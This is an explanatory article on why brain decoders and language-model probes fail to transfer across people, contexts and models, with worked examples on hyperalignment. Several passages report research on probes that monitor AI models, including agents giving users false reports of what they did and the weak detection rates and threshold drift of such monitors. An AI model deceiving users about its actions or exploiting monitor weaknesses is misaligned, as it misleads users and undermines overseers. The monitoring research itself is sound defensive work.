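# Transfer failures of neural decoders across people, contexts and AI models

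## What a neural decoder is and how its transfer is tested

A neural decoder is a classifier or regression that infers something about a person from their brain activity, such as which picture they are looking at or which of two actions they intend. Neuroscientists fit a decoder to labeled recordings and then apply it to new ones. Researchers do much the same with the internal activity of large language models, and they call their decoders probes. In both fields, a decoder that works well in its training setting often works badly on another person, in another scanning session or task, on another kind of text, or in an updated model. A decoder transfers if it still works in the new setting.

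### From blood flow to a response pattern

Much of the human evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygenation. When neurons in a patch of tissue become more active, they use more energy and blood flow to the patch rises. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* describes the resulting signal as an indirect measure that mixes changes in blood flow, blood volume and oxygenation. The review *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity* notes that the blood response comes a few seconds after the neural activity.

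The scanner divides the brain into voxels, small blocks of tissue a few millimetres on a side, and records one number per voxel per scan. In *Classification of Self-Driven Mental Tasks from Whole-Brain Activity Patterns*, the voxels measured 3 × 3 × 4 mm, and each two-second scan produced about 40,000 numbers. Such a list of values, treated as one vector, is called a response pattern. Most studies keep only the voxels of one region. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) describes the standard picture, in which each pattern from a region with N voxels is a point in an N-dimensional space, and decoding means finding a boundary that separates the points of one condition from those of another. The same picture applies to other recordings, where each dimension can be a single neuron, an electrode or a magnetic sensor.

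### The linear decoder and the probe

Most decoders in this literature are linear. Training produces a list of weights **w**, one per voxel, and the decoder multiplies each voxel's activity by its weight and adds up the results:

score = **w**·**x** = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N

If the score exceeds a threshold, the decoder outputs one label, and otherwise the other. (Many papers add a constant b to the score and look only at its sign, which amounts to a threshold of −b.)

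Suppose a decoder reads three voxels with weights (1, −2, 0.5) and outputs "face" if the weighted sum exceeds 1 and "house" otherwise. A face evokes the pattern (3, 1, 2), which scores 3 − 2 + 1 = 2, so the decoder outputs "face". A house evokes (1, 1, 2), which scores 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, so the decoder outputs "house".

A typical fMRI study has hundreds of observations and far more voxels, so many different lists of weights fit the training data equally well. Varoquaux, Raamana and colleagues (2016) explain in *Assessing and tuning brain decoders* that the fitting procedure usually chooses among them by minimising the errors on the training data plus a penalty, most often on large weights. This penalty does not favour weights that would also work for another person.

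A language-model probe applies the same operation to a language model's hidden activations. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers computes a vector of activations for every token. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines the probe as a second classifier that maps these vectors to some property, while the original model only generates them. In the simplest version described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), the probe computes **w**·**x** for each token, averages over the tokens, and compares the result with a threshold τ. The paper studies probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed probes that Google now runs on user-facing versions of its Gemini model. Because the model computes its activations anyway, the probe adds little computation.

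A working decoder shows that the activity carries information about the label, but not that the brain or the model uses that information. Ritchie and colleagues point to the primary visual cortex, where decoders easily recover the orientation of a striped pattern even though the cortical columns that code for orientation are finer than a typical voxel. Some of the competing explanations attribute this to large-scale biases in how the region maps the visual field, or to responses at the edges of the stimulus. Similarly, Belinkov points out that probes can detect a property that the model doesn't use in its own predictions. A decoder that relies on a side effect of one experiment can't be expected to transfer to another experiment that lacks it.

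### Held-out data, accuracy and AUROC

A decoder's accuracy on its training data doesn't show how well it will work on new data. Varoquaux and colleagues point out that a lookup table of training images and their labels would make no errors on those images but would be useless on any others. Researchers therefore train the decoder on part of the data and test it on the rest. Usually they repeat this with different parts held out and average the results, which is called cross-validation. Scans taken close together in time resemble each other, so the held-out part should be a whole block, such as a scanner run, a session or a person.

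Accuracy is the share of held-out cases that the decoder labels correctly, and it means little without the chance level. Guessing gives 50% with two equally common labels and 16.67% with six, so the 63.08% that a six-way decoder reached in *Replay in the human visual cortex during brief task pauses* is a strong result. Accuracy is also noisy when the test set is small. A decoder that gets 14 of 20 two-way trials right is 70% accurate, but guessing would do at least as well about 6% of the time. Varoquaux and colleagues found typical confidence intervals of around 10% in neuroimaging, which is as large as many of the effects under study.

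Accuracy also misleads when one label is rare. If 37 of 332 cases are positive, a decoder that labels every case negative is right 89% of the time. Papers on probes therefore mostly report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. For example, if two positives score 0.9 and 0.4 and three negatives score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the positive scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

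In use, however, a probe needs a threshold, and its detection and false-alarm rates at that threshold are its operating point. A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most positives when the threshold is set for few false alarms. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents carry out everyday tasks such as returning a purchase, and used a second model to judge whether each agent's report to the user matched what it had actually done. They trained linear probes to flag false claims in the transcripts. Their data had 37 positives among 332 cases. The probe for outright false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set for false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, it caught 7 of the 37 deceptive runs. It caught 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%.

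Even the 5% setting is less comfortable than it sounds, because the false-alarm rate there counts single turns and the detection rate counts whole runs. Runs in the benchmark average 16 turns. If false alarms fell independently, a 5% rate per turn would trip at least one alarm in more than half of the honest runs. (They probably cluster, so the true figure should be lower.)

### Tests within and between people, sessions and tasks

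The held-out data determine what a test shows. In within-subject classification, researchers train and test the decoder on different scans from the same person. In between-subject classification, they test it on a person left out of training. This requires matching voxels across brains, and the default method is anatomical alignment, which matches brains by shape and position in a standard atlas. Some methods also fit a map between brains from their responses (functional alignment). In *Hyperalignment*, Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2020) require that the test data play no part in fitting this map either.

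Other tests keep the person the same and change the context. A cross-session test trains the decoder on one scanner visit and tests it on another. Varoquaux and colleagues note that this is harder than holding out part of each session. A cross-task test changes what the person is doing. For example, *Decoding the contents and strength of imagery before volitional engagement* trained a decoder on people looking at red and green gratings and tested it on the same people imagining them. A cross-stimulus test keeps the task the same and changes the pictures, sounds or sentences.

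Uithol, Görgen and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of context and reason on the neural correlates of intentions*, ran an ordinary test and a cross-context test in one experiment. Their 26 participants saw a breakfast or supermarket scene with a one-sentence situation, and decided whether to open an item or place it somewhere. A scanner recorded their brain activity during the delay before they answered. The researchers trained a decoder on four of five runs and tested it on the fifth. When training and test trials shared the same scene and the same reason for acting, accuracy was 54.3% to 56.2% in four brain regions, modestly but reliably above 50%. When the scene changed, accuracy fell to 49.8% to 51.9%, which was not significantly different from chance in any region.

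The same distinctions apply to language models. Researchers can test a probe on new text in the model it was trained on, in the same model after further training, or in a different model. In each case, they can leave the probe unchanged (a frozen probe) or train it afresh with new labels (a refit probe).

### Three reasons a transfer can fail

Accuracy near chance, like that found by Uithol and colleagues across scenes, can have quite different causes. The information may be missing from the new brain or context, it may be in different coordinates, or the decoder's threshold may no longer be right. The toy decoder can fail in each of these ways.

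If a second person's three voxels respond with (2, 1, 2) to both faces and houses, the information that distinguishes them is missing, and no choice of weights will separate the two. The only remedy is to change the decoder's input by using another brain region, a finer measurement, more data per stimulus or, for a probe, another layer.

Now suppose that in a third person the first two voxels have exchanged roles, so that a face evokes (1, 3, 2) and a house still evokes (1, 1, 2). The old weights score the face −4 and the house 0, which is the wrong order. Yet the third brain separates faces from houses exactly as well as the first did. The information has only changed coordinates, so swapping the two voxels back restores the decoder completely. Real brains need a more complicated map than a swap, but the same logic applies. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) point out in *Representational geometry*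 that comparing activity patterns voxel by voxel requires such a correspondence map, while comparing the distances between patterns does not. In the toy case the distance from face to house is 2 in both brains, which suggests how one could discover that a map exists.

In a fourth person, the voxels have the right roles, but the third voxel's signal is always 4 units higher, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the stimulus. Faces now score 4 and houses 2. Both exceed the threshold of 1, so the decoder labels everything "face" and its accuracy drops to chance, although it still ranks every face above every house. Moving the threshold to 3 restores its accuracy.

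Something similar happens in language models. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) took a detector that reads a model's compliance from its activations, fitted it separately in 20 subject domains, and tested each version on all the others. The AUROC fell only from 0.952 within a domain to 0.943 across domains. But a threshold set for 5% false alarms in one domain gave a median false alarm rate of 7% in the others, and 26–31% at the 95th percentile.

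Two measurements are usually enough to distinguish the three cases. If the frozen decoder's AUROC holds up in the new setting while its accuracy falls, the threshold is wrong for that setting. If the frozen AUROC falls but a refit decoder does well, the information is present in different coordinates. If the refit decoder also fails, the information may be absent, but this is the weakest of the three inferences, because a refit can fail when it has too few examples, and a linear decoder can miss information that a more flexible one would find. The intention study's decoders worked within a scene, which by this reasoning rules out a plain absence of information. Its accuracies alone don't show how much of the failure across scenes came from changed patterns and how much from a shifted threshold.

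The diagnosis matters because the repairs require very different data. Choosing a threshold for a given false-alarm rate requires only negative examples from the new setting, which are often plentiful. Mapping between coordinate systems typically requires the responses of both brains or both models to the same inputs, but those inputs need not involve the state the decoder is meant to detect. Refitting the decoder requires new labels for that state.

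### When fresh labels are unobtainable

Within-subject decoding avoids most of these problems, since anyone with enough labelled data from the new person can train a new decoder. But the most interesting states often have no labels. Haynes and colleagues (2007), in *Reading hidden intentions in the human brain*, let people covertly choose whether to add or subtract two numbers and hold the choice in mind, and decoded it from activity in the prefrontal cortex during the delay. The accuracy was 70% before the numbers appeared, according to the Max Planck Society's *Revealing secret intentions in the brain* (2007). The labels came from the participants, who showed after each delay which task they had prepared. Someone who wants to keep an intention hidden will not do that, so a decoder for that person has to be trained on other people or on the person's other, harmless intentions.

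Reliable labels are even harder to obtain for AI models. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that testing a detector of strategic deception requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the field lacks them. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice behaves deceptively, but this may be a conditioned response, with no aim of making Alice believe anything. A model told to play a liar may simply be following instructions. A prompt meant to make a model lie sometimes appears to change what the model believes, in which case its false statement is honest.

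When a model deceives strategically, its own answers are useless as labels, so a probe for such deception must be trained in situations where the truth is known and then transfer to the case of interest. Researchers cannot check whether the transfer worked in that case, so their confidence in the probe has to rest on how it performed in other settings and on reasons to think that the case resembles them.

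## Why a decoder trained on one brain fails on another

Finger presses are a clean test case because each finger evokes a distinct pattern in the sensorimotor cortex. *Towards a common template for neural reinforcement of finger individuation* (Kilmarx, Oblak and colleagues, 2021) analysed scans of 17 healthy people who pressed one of four fingers of the right hand on cue. A decoder trained on a person's own data identified the finger correctly 94.7% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When the researchers aligned the brains anatomically to a standard atlas and trained a decoder on the other participants, accuracy was only 46.0%.

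The information survived the atlas step. When the researchers warped each person's data into the atlas and trained a new decoder on that same person, it still reached 94.0%. Functional alignment raised the between-subject decoder to 88.8%, though this is a favorable estimate because they had fitted the maps on presses of the same four fingers. When they left one finger out of the fitting, the decoder still identified that finger correctly 69.3% of the time. So most of the failure came from a poor match between one person's voxels and another's.

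### The same information in a different layout

The standard explanation, from Haxby and colleagues, is that people share much of the information a region carries, but the fine-scale patterns that carry it differ from brain to brain. By information they mean which stimuli evoke similar response patterns and which evoke very different ones. Voxel 37 might respond most to the index finger in one person and to the little finger in the next. A decoder trained on the first person learns a weight that suits voxel 37 in that brain, then applies it to a different kind of signal in the second. The same happens with hundreds of other voxels.

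These personal layouts seem to be stable. In *Toward open sharing of task-based fMRI data*, researchers trained a classifier to recognise people from maps of their brain activity and tested it on maps from a different scanner run. It picked the right person out of 337 in 66.9% of cases, where chance was 0.3%. (Some of this probably came from sources other than functional layout, such as leftover differences in brain shape or in which tasks each person had done.)

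Larger landmarks also vary between people. Almost everyone has a patch on the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, that responds preferentially to faces. But *Individual variation in the functional lateralization of human ventral temporal cortex* (Blauch, Plaut and colleagues, 2025) describes substantial variation in the location, size, shape, number and favoured hemisphere of such regions. Many studies therefore include a "localizer", a scan used only to find the region in each participant.

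### Why atlas registration leaves the mismatch

Anatomical alignment stretches and bends each brain until its shape and folds match those of a template. It does not use information about what each voxel responds to, so it lines up function only to the extent that the folds predict where each function is located.

Some registration methods use functional data, but they still have to produce a smooth map. Jeganathan, Paton and colleagues (2024) explain in *Integrating anatomical and functional landmarks for interparticipant alignment of imaging data* that these methods look for a smooth, invertible transformation that preserves topology, so neighbouring points stay neighbours. Suppose three patches along a strip of cortex respond to faces, hands and tools, in that order, and in another person the order is hands, faces, tools. Stretching the strip cannot swap the first two patches or turn one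 face patch into two. Functional alignment drops this constraint. It predicts each voxel of the target brain from a weighted sum of the source brain's voxels, which can lie anywhere in the region.

### A rotated brain

A two-voxel example shows how much a mismatch can lower a decoder's accuracy. In person A, faces evoke the pattern (1, 0) and houses evoke (−1, 0), and each voxel adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A's decoder has weights **w** = (1, 0) and a threshold of 0, so it uses only the sign of the first voxel's response. It makes an error only when noise pushes that response past zero, which is two standard deviations from its mean. Its accuracy is therefore Φ(1/0.5) = Φ(2) = 97.7%, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

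Person B has the same two patterns, rotated by an angle θ. Faces now evoke (cos θ, sin θ) and houses evoke the opposite. In the first voxel the signal has shrunk from 1 to cos θ, while the noise is still 0.5:

accuracy of A's decoder on B = Φ(cos θ / 0.5)

This gives an accuracy of 97.7% at 0°, 84.1% at 60° and 50% at 90°, where the first voxel no longer distinguishes faces from houses. Past 90° the decoder does worse than guessing, with an accuracy of 15.9% at 120° and 2.3% at 180°.

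B's brain separates faces from houses equally well at all these angles. A decoder trained on B has the weights (cos θ, sin θ). Its average score for a face is cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, with the same noise of 0.5, so its accuracy is always 97.7%. Rotating B's patterns back by θ and then applying A's decoder gives the same result.

Training on more people doesn't solve this. If the angle varies at random from person to person, the average face pattern across people is (0, 0), so a decoder trained on the pooled data has no consistent pattern to learn. Adding voxels makes transfer worse, because two random directions in a space of N voxels typically have a cosine of around ±1/√N. For 100 voxels that is ±0.1, which gives an accuracy of Φ(0.1/0.5) ≈ 58% or Φ(−0.1/0.5) ≈ 42%. Decoders often transfer better than this between anatomically aligned brains, so part of the pattern must already line up rather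 than being rotated purely at random.

### Why coarse distinctions survive

Which part of the pattern lines up between brains depends on spatial scale. Suppose the difference between the responses to faces and houses varies along the cortex as a wave, and B's map is shifted by 4 mm relative to A's, about one voxel in many scans. Shifting a wave by a fraction of its length is equivalent to rotating it by the same fraction of a full circle. (The two coordinates are now the original wave and the same wave moved by a quarter of its length, instead of the two voxels.) If the wave is 48 mm long, the shift is a 30° rotation, and with the same signal and noise as before, A's decoder reaches 95.8% accuracy on B. At 24 mm the rotation is 60° and accuracy is 84.1%. At 16 mm the rotation is 90° and accuracy falls to chance. A registration error that hardly affects decoding from a broad pattern can therefore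 ruin decoding from a fine one. Real brains differ by more than a shift, but I wouldn't expect the other differences to favour fine patterns.

In *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025) measured how many dimensions of visual cortex activity two people share. They used brain scans of people who had viewed the same 766 natural images. They broke the responses into dimensions, each a weighted combination of voxels, ranked these by how much variance they explained, and tested on held-out images which ones were shared. With anatomical alignment alone, they could detect only about the first ten, which corresponded to broad gradients across the cortex. After functional alignment, they found shared dimensions over slightly more than two orders of magnitude in rank, with the number of images setting the upper limit. They acknowledge that better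 anatomical registration might raise the figure of ten, since they aligned the brains to a standard volume template and more precise methods exist.

Poldrack, Halchenko and Hanson (2009), in *Decoding the Large-Scale Structure of Brain Function by Classifying Mental States*, trained classifiers on some people and used them to identify which of a diverse set of mental tasks other people were doing. The classifiers were right 80% of the time, where chance was 13%. They worked without hyperalignment, which dates from 2011, because mental tasks differ in which large-scale networks they engage, and those networks are big enough for an atlas to line up across people. A neural network that the researchers trained on the same data recovered a small number of dimensions common to all the tasks, which fits this explanation.

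Jeganathan and colleagues classified whole-cortex activity maps into 18 conditions, such as moving the left hand or viewing faces. Across 20 people, anatomical alignment alone gave 87.2% accuracy, where chance is 5.6%. Functional alignment alone, with maps fitted on an hour of film viewing, gave 85.6%, and a blend of the two reached 93.6%. The 18 conditions were much easier to tell apart in another person's brain than four fingers were, so the number of labels matters less than the scale of the patterns that distinguish them.

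Haxby and colleagues report an attempt to identify short film segments, out of more than a thousand, from other people's responses. Accuracy was 1.0% after anatomical alignment and 13.7% after functional alignment. The relative improvement was largest in small regions, which have little coarse structure that can be matched with an atlas.

Finer distinctions sometimes transfer between people, though. In *Using fMRI Brain Activation to Identify Cognitive States*, Shinkareva, Mason and colleagues (2008) showed participants line drawings of five tools and five dwellings. A decoder trained on other participants' data could identify both the category and the individual object. When the decoder was trained on the participant's own data, it identified the category more accurately than the object.

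### Two classifiers in the same voxels

Clithero, Smith and colleagues (2011), in *Within- and cross-participant classifiers reveal different neural coding of information*, compared the two kinds of decoding region by region. Sixteen young men in a scanner looked at pictures of women's faces and at sums of money that they could win or lose. The researchers moved a small sphere of up to 123 voxels through the brain and, at each position, trained a linear decoder to tell faces from money. One version trained on four of a person's runs and tested on the fifth. The other trained on 15 people and tested on the sixteenth. Both used the same voxels in the same atlas space, without smoothing. The best sphere in each region gave these accuracies, where chance is 50%:

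| Region | Trained on the same person | Trained on other people |
|---|---|---|
| Early visual cortex | 83.6% | 57.6% |
| Right fusiform face area | 79.7% | 62.1% |
| Left fusiform face area | 77.6% | 58.7% |
| Ventromedial prefrontal cortex | 61.6% | 54.5% |

The between-subject decoders did worse in every region, despite having far more training data. Early visual cortex was the best region within a person but did worse than both fusiform areas across people. The topography account predicts something like this, since the fusiform area responds to faces as a whole patch, in roughly the same place in most people, while in early visual cortex the decoder must rely on finer detail.

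Missing information cannot explain the failure in this study, because decoders trained on the same person worked in the same voxels. A shifted threshold is unlikely, because the researchers had scaled every voxel to the same average signal in each run. The remaining explanations are a difference in coordinates and a real difference between people in what a region represents. Clithero and colleagues call the patterns in visual cortex "largely idiosyncratic", which is compatible with either. To separate the two, they would have had to align the brains functionally and measure how much of the gap closed.

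### When people differ in more than layout

Some failures reflect real differences in how people perceive something or do a task. In a possible example from the same experiment, the men chose repeatedly after the scan between spending more money to see a more attractive face and spending less to see a less attractive one. The more a man was willing to spend, the better a decoder could tell faces from money using activity in his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region that many studies link to valuing rewards (a correlation of 0.59). The correlation was not significant in the visual or fusiform areas. With 16 people this is suggestive at best, but if it holds, the patterns in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex differ between people because their preferences do.

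*Decoding Speech Perception by Native and Non-Native Speakers Using Single-Trial Electrophysiological Data* describes decoders that identify speech sounds from EEG, which records electrical activity at the scalp. Decoders trained on a listener's own data were right 64% of the time for native English speakers and 61% for native Dutch speakers, so the sounds were about equally decodable in both groups. A decoder trained on native English speakers raised accuracy to 72% for other native English speakers but lowered it to 59% for the Dutch speakers. Differences in head shape and electrode position affect both groups, so they can't easily explain why only the English speakers gained. More likely, the Dutch listeners' brains processed the sounds somewhat differently.

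People can also get the same score using different mental processes. Working-memory studies have found that native English speakers who silently rehearse words faster can hold longer lists in mind. The link is much weaker among native Mandarin speakers, who do better on the task overall. A decoder that predicts memory span from rehearsal-related activity could therefore work well on English speakers and poorly on Mandarin speakers, even if their brains were perfectly aligned.

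How can one tell such a difference from a coordinate mismatch? The distances between patterns are a good place to start, since a rotation doesn't change them: in the two-voxel example, faces and houses are 2 apart in both A and B. Now take a person C whose faces evoke (0.3, 0) and whose houses evoke (−0.3, 0). They are only 0.6 apart, and C's own best decoder reaches Φ(0.3/0.5) = 72.6%. No rotation can bring C up to A's 97.7%, because C's responses simply distinguish the two categories less well. (One has to measure noise as well as distance here, since a noisier scan also lowers accuracy.)

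A second check is to fit the alignment on something unrelated to the task, such as a film, and see whether the decoder recovers. If it does, the mismatch was mainly in coordinates. If a gap remains and correlates with people's behaviour or native language, a real difference is more likely. A gap alone doesn't prove a real difference, because the alignment may have been fitted on too little data. Gauthaman and colleagues found that even after functional alignment, a person-specific part of the response to images gradually emerged at higher ranks. They leave open whether it reflects meaningful differences in how people see.

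### When the training sample is the problem

A decoder can also learn something that holds for most of the people in its training sample but not for everyone. All of Clithero and colleagues' participants, for instance, were young heterosexual men. If their decoder failed on an older woman, that failure alone wouldn't show whether her brain had a different layout or the sample was too narrow.

Greene, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Brain–phenotype models fail for individuals who defy sample stereotypes*, studied this failure in decoders that predict a trait. They divided each brain into 268 regions, correlated the activity of every pair of regions over time, and used the correlations to classify people as high or low scorers on cognitive tests. In their main dataset of 129 people scanned at Yale, the classifiers beat chance on 14 of 16 tests. They retrained each classifier 100 times on different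 subsets of the participants, and for most tests the classifiers kept misclassifying the same minority of people.

The misclassified people tended not to fit the usual profile of high or low scorers. Participants with more education generally scored higher on the tests, and the classifiers often got it wrong for those who scored low despite a long education or high despite a short one. Age, race and head motion in the scanner showed similar links. High scorers who did not identify as white were often misclassified as low scorers, although the classifiers had no information about race. Greene and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a mixture of the tested ability and the typical characteristics of people who do well on the test. In most cases the brain measure still predicted the score after they controlled for these characteristics, so the models weren't relying on them alone.

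The failures also carried over between datasets. Classifiers trained on correctly classified people in one dataset did worse than chance on misclassified people in another. Flipping the sign of each brain measure raised accuracy on the misclassified people to 64% in one pair of datasets and 76% in the other. Selection explains part of this, because a misclassified person is by definition someone whose score contradicts the model's prediction, so a reversed model should do well on a group of such people. But selection doesn't explain why education predicts who is misclassified, a link that also appeared among the 664 people in the Human Connectome Project.

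A coordinate mismatch is a poor explanation for these errors. Averaging over whole regions removes most of the fine-scale layout, and Greene and colleagues found no consistent difference in connectivity between the people their models got right and those they got wrong. The two groups differed in how connectivity related to the test score.

Accuracy alone does not show whether a decoder fails because the new person's patterns are rotated or because their labels are swapped. In the two-voxel example, suppose B's patterns are rotated by 180° from A's, while another person, D, has the same patterns as A but with the labels swapped. A's decoder scores 2.3% on both. Telling B and D apart requires their responses to something unrelated to the label, such as the same film. B's responses to the film will match A's only after a rotation. D's will already match, so no alignment fitted on the film will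 help the decoder with D.

The remedy also differs, since a bad sample calls for better recruitment or separate models. In the speech study, decoders trained on all 22 listeners, English and Dutch together, outperformed the within-listener decoders for both groups. Pooling works less well if brain activity relates to the label in opposite directions in different people, because the opposing relations cancel out. Greene and colleagues suggest building separate models for such groups, which requires recording the characteristics that distinguish them.

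## Hyperalignment by Procrustes rotation

In the two-voxel example, turning B's patterns back by θ restored A's decoder to full accuracy. For real brains the right rotation is unknown, but one can estimate it from paired responses, meaning both brains' responses to the same inputs. A film works well as the input because it evokes thousands of different patterns, and the timing shows which of B's patterns goes with which of A's. *A Common, High-Dimensional Model of the Representational Space* (Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues, 2011) introduced hyperalignment, a method that estimates a rotation for each person this way and then applies it to data from other experiments.

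### Finding the rotation

Write A's responses as a matrix X_A with one row per film moment and one column per voxel, and B's as X_B with the rows in the same order. The rows correspond across the two people but the columns don't, since voxel 37 in B has no special relation to voxel 37 in A. Multiplying X_B by a square matrix R replaces each of B's voxels with a weighted sum of all of B's voxels. The goal is the R that brings the result closest to X_A:

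min over orthogonal R of ‖X_B R − X_A‖²

The double bars stand for the sum of squared entries. "Orthogonal" means that RRᵀ is the identity matrix (Rᵀ is R with its rows and columns exchanged), which limits R to rotations and reflections. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which Schönemann solved in 1966. Expanding the square gives

‖X_B R − X_A‖² = ‖X_B‖² + ‖X_A‖² − 2 tr(RᵀC), where C = X_BᵀX_A

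and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The first two terms don't depend on R, because a rotation doesn't change the length of any row. So the best R is the one that makes tr(RᵀC) as large as possible. Each entry of C measures how strongly one of B's voxels and one of A's voxels rise and fall together over the film.

The singular value decomposition splits C into UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ has non-negative numbers σ₁, σ₂, … on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Substituting this in, the trace becomes σ₁Z₁₁ + σ₂Z₂₂ + …, with Z = VᵀRᵀU. Z is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too and none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is therefore largest when Z is the identity, which gives

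R = UVᵀ

In the two-voxel example at θ = 90°, A's decoder did no better than guessing on B. Suppose A responds to two moments of a film with (2, 0) and (0, 1), and B responds with the same patterns turned by 90°, (0, 2) and (−1, 0). Then C has the rows (0, −1) and (4, 0), with singular values 4 and 1. The solution R = UVᵀ drops the singular values and keeps the directions, so R has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). Multiplying B's film responses by R gives (2, 0) and (0, 1), which are exactly A's responses.

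The same R also works for patterns that weren't used to fit it. B's faces evoke (0, 1), which R turns into (1, 0), and B's houses evoke (0, −1), which R turns into (−1, 0). These are A's patterns, so A's decoder is again right 97.7% of the time on B, without any labeled faces or houses from B.

Fitting R on the faces and houses would have been worse. Those two patterns lie on one line, so C has the rows (0, 0) and (2, 0), and one of its singular values is zero. Both the correct rotation and a matrix that swaps the two voxels then align the faces and houses perfectly. The swap would send B's response to the second film moment to (0, −1), the opposite of A's. The fit determines R only in the directions that the stimuli excite, and covering every direction with 500 voxels takes at least 500 independent patterns.

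### Why a rotation and not any linear map

If x and y are two of B's patterns, their difference after the map is (x − y)R. Its squared length is (x − y)RRᵀ(x − y)ᵀ, which equals the squared length of x − y because RRᵀ is the identity. The map therefore preserves the distance between every pair of patterns.

This is why no rotation could bring person C up to A's accuracy. It also means that when a decoder's accuracy recovers after a Procrustes fit, the information must already have been in the new brain.

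The restriction also limits overfitting. A free linear map between two sets of 500 voxels has 250,000 weights, and a rotation has about half as many degrees of freedom. In their 2020 review, Haxby and colleagues report that methods which mostly preserve distances generalise better to new data. Canonical correlation analysis, which finds correlated combinations of voxels in two brains and doesn't have to preserve distances, did worse unless the researchers pushed it towards a rotation. In their experience, loosening the constraint a little improved accuracy. But when Andreella, Finos and Lindquist (2022) tested a relaxed version in three visual regions, in *Enhanced hyperalignment via spatial prior information*, the strict rotation was best in all of them.

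### From two brains to a group

With more than two people, one could rotate everyone to match a single person, but then that person's noise would become part of the target. Hyperalignment builds a group average in three passes instead:

1. Choose one person as the reference. Rotate a second person to match, and average the two. Rotate a third to match that average, average again, and continue through the group.
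2. Rotate everyone afresh to match the result of the first pass, then take the average over all of them with equal weights.
3. Rotate everyone to match this new average, and keep each person's R.

Each coordinate of the final shared space is a weighted mixture of voxels, not a place in the brain, and the weights differ from person to person. Multiplying by Rᵀ maps a pattern from the shared space into one person's voxels.

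In the first pass, each step gives the newest person half the weight, so in a group of 21 the last person makes up half of the result and the first two contribute less than a millionth each. The second pass weights everyone equally, but it starts from this uneven target, so the final space still depends on the order in which people enter.

### The *Raiders of the Lost Ark* experiment

Haxby and colleagues scanned 21 people, ten at Princeton and eleven at Dartmouth, while they watched all of *Raiders of the Lost Ark*. The researchers collected 2,205 scans from each person, one every three seconds. They analysed 1,000 voxels, 500 per hemisphere, in ventral temporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain that responds to faces, objects and scenes.

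The first test was to identify which 18-second segment of the film a person was watching by comparing their response with other people's. The researchers fitted the rotations on one half of the film and tested on the other. They counted an identification as correct only if the person's response correlated better with the others' average response to that segment than with their average response to any of more than 1,000 other segments.

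For the second and third tests, they fitted the rotations on the whole film and applied them to separate experiments with still pictures. The ten people at Princeton saw seven categories of faces and objects, and the eleven at Dartmouth saw six animal species. A decoder trained on all but one participant classified the pictures that the left-out person was viewing.

| Test | Chance | Anatomical alignment | Hyperalignment | Hyperalignment, 35 dimensions | Trained on the same person |
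|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film segments | under 1% | 32.0% | 70.6% | 68.3% | not possible |
| Faces and objects | 14.3% | 44.6% | 63.9% | 64.8% | 63.2% |
| Animal species | 16.7% | 37.4% | 68.0% | 67.6% | 68.9% |

In both picture tests, a decoder trained on other people's hyperaligned data did as well as one trained on the person's own. The two kinds of decoder also made similar mistakes. For example, both mostly confused animals of the same class, such as the two birds.

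These patterns may still contain features specific to each person. The between-subject decoder for faces and objects had 441 training patterns, and the within-subject decoder had 49. A larger sample can make up for an imperfect alignment, and Haxby and colleagues acknowledge that more data per person would improve the within-subject decoder.

The researchers tested whether the rotations worked on pictures of animals only because the film also contains animals. They removed every moment that showed a monkey, dog, insect or bird, along with the 30 seconds after it, and fitted the rotations again. Accuracy hardly changed, at 65.0% for faces and objects and 67.1% for animal species. The film's variety and length did matter. Rotations fitted on the still pictures transferred poorly to the film, and accuracy peaked only when the fit included about 85 minutes of viewing.

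The shared space starts with 1,000 dimensions, as many as there are voxels. The researchers ranked these dimensions by how much of the variance in the average film response they explained and kept only the top ones. Accuracy was still rising at 20 dimensions, and with 35 it matched the full space on all three tests. Although 35 dimensions were enough for these tests, Gauthaman and colleagues used a more sensitive method and detected shared dimensions far beyond that number.

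The rotations also predict where a person's functional areas lie. The researchers projected other people's responses to faces and houses into the person's voxels and marked those that responded more strongly to one than the other. The marked areas closely matched the face and place areas that a localizer scan had found in that person.

### A test in motor cortex

Al-Wasity, Vogt and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperalignment of motor cortical areas based on motor imagery during action observation*, tried the method on the left primary motor and premotor cortex. In one session, ten people watched stick figures perform 25 arm actions and imagined doing the same. Each action was a computer-generated blend of lifting, knocking and throwing. In another session, they imagined the three pure actions in front of a black screen, and a decoder had to identify which action they were imagining.

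Chance accuracy was 33%. After anatomical alignment, a between-subject decoder, trained on the other participants, reached about 37%, while a within-subject decoder reached 48.3%. With rotations fitted on the 25 blends, the between-subject decoder reached 67.1%.

That last figure is too high because the researchers ran the alignment with 2,000 different orders of participants and used the order with the highest accuracy on the imagery data. The median over all orders was 52.9%, which is a fairer estimate of what the method achieves and puts the gain over anatomical alignment at about 16 percentage points rather than 30. The researchers also chose which 130 voxels to analyse by how well they classified the imagined actions in the same session, which probably inflates every figure, including the one for within-subject decoding.

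In another version of the test, the researchers built the shared space from nine people and then rotated the tenth into it. Accuracy was 54.6%. This number is more relevant for applying an existing decoder to a new person, since that person won't have helped to build the space. The method still required recording the new person during the 25 blended actions.

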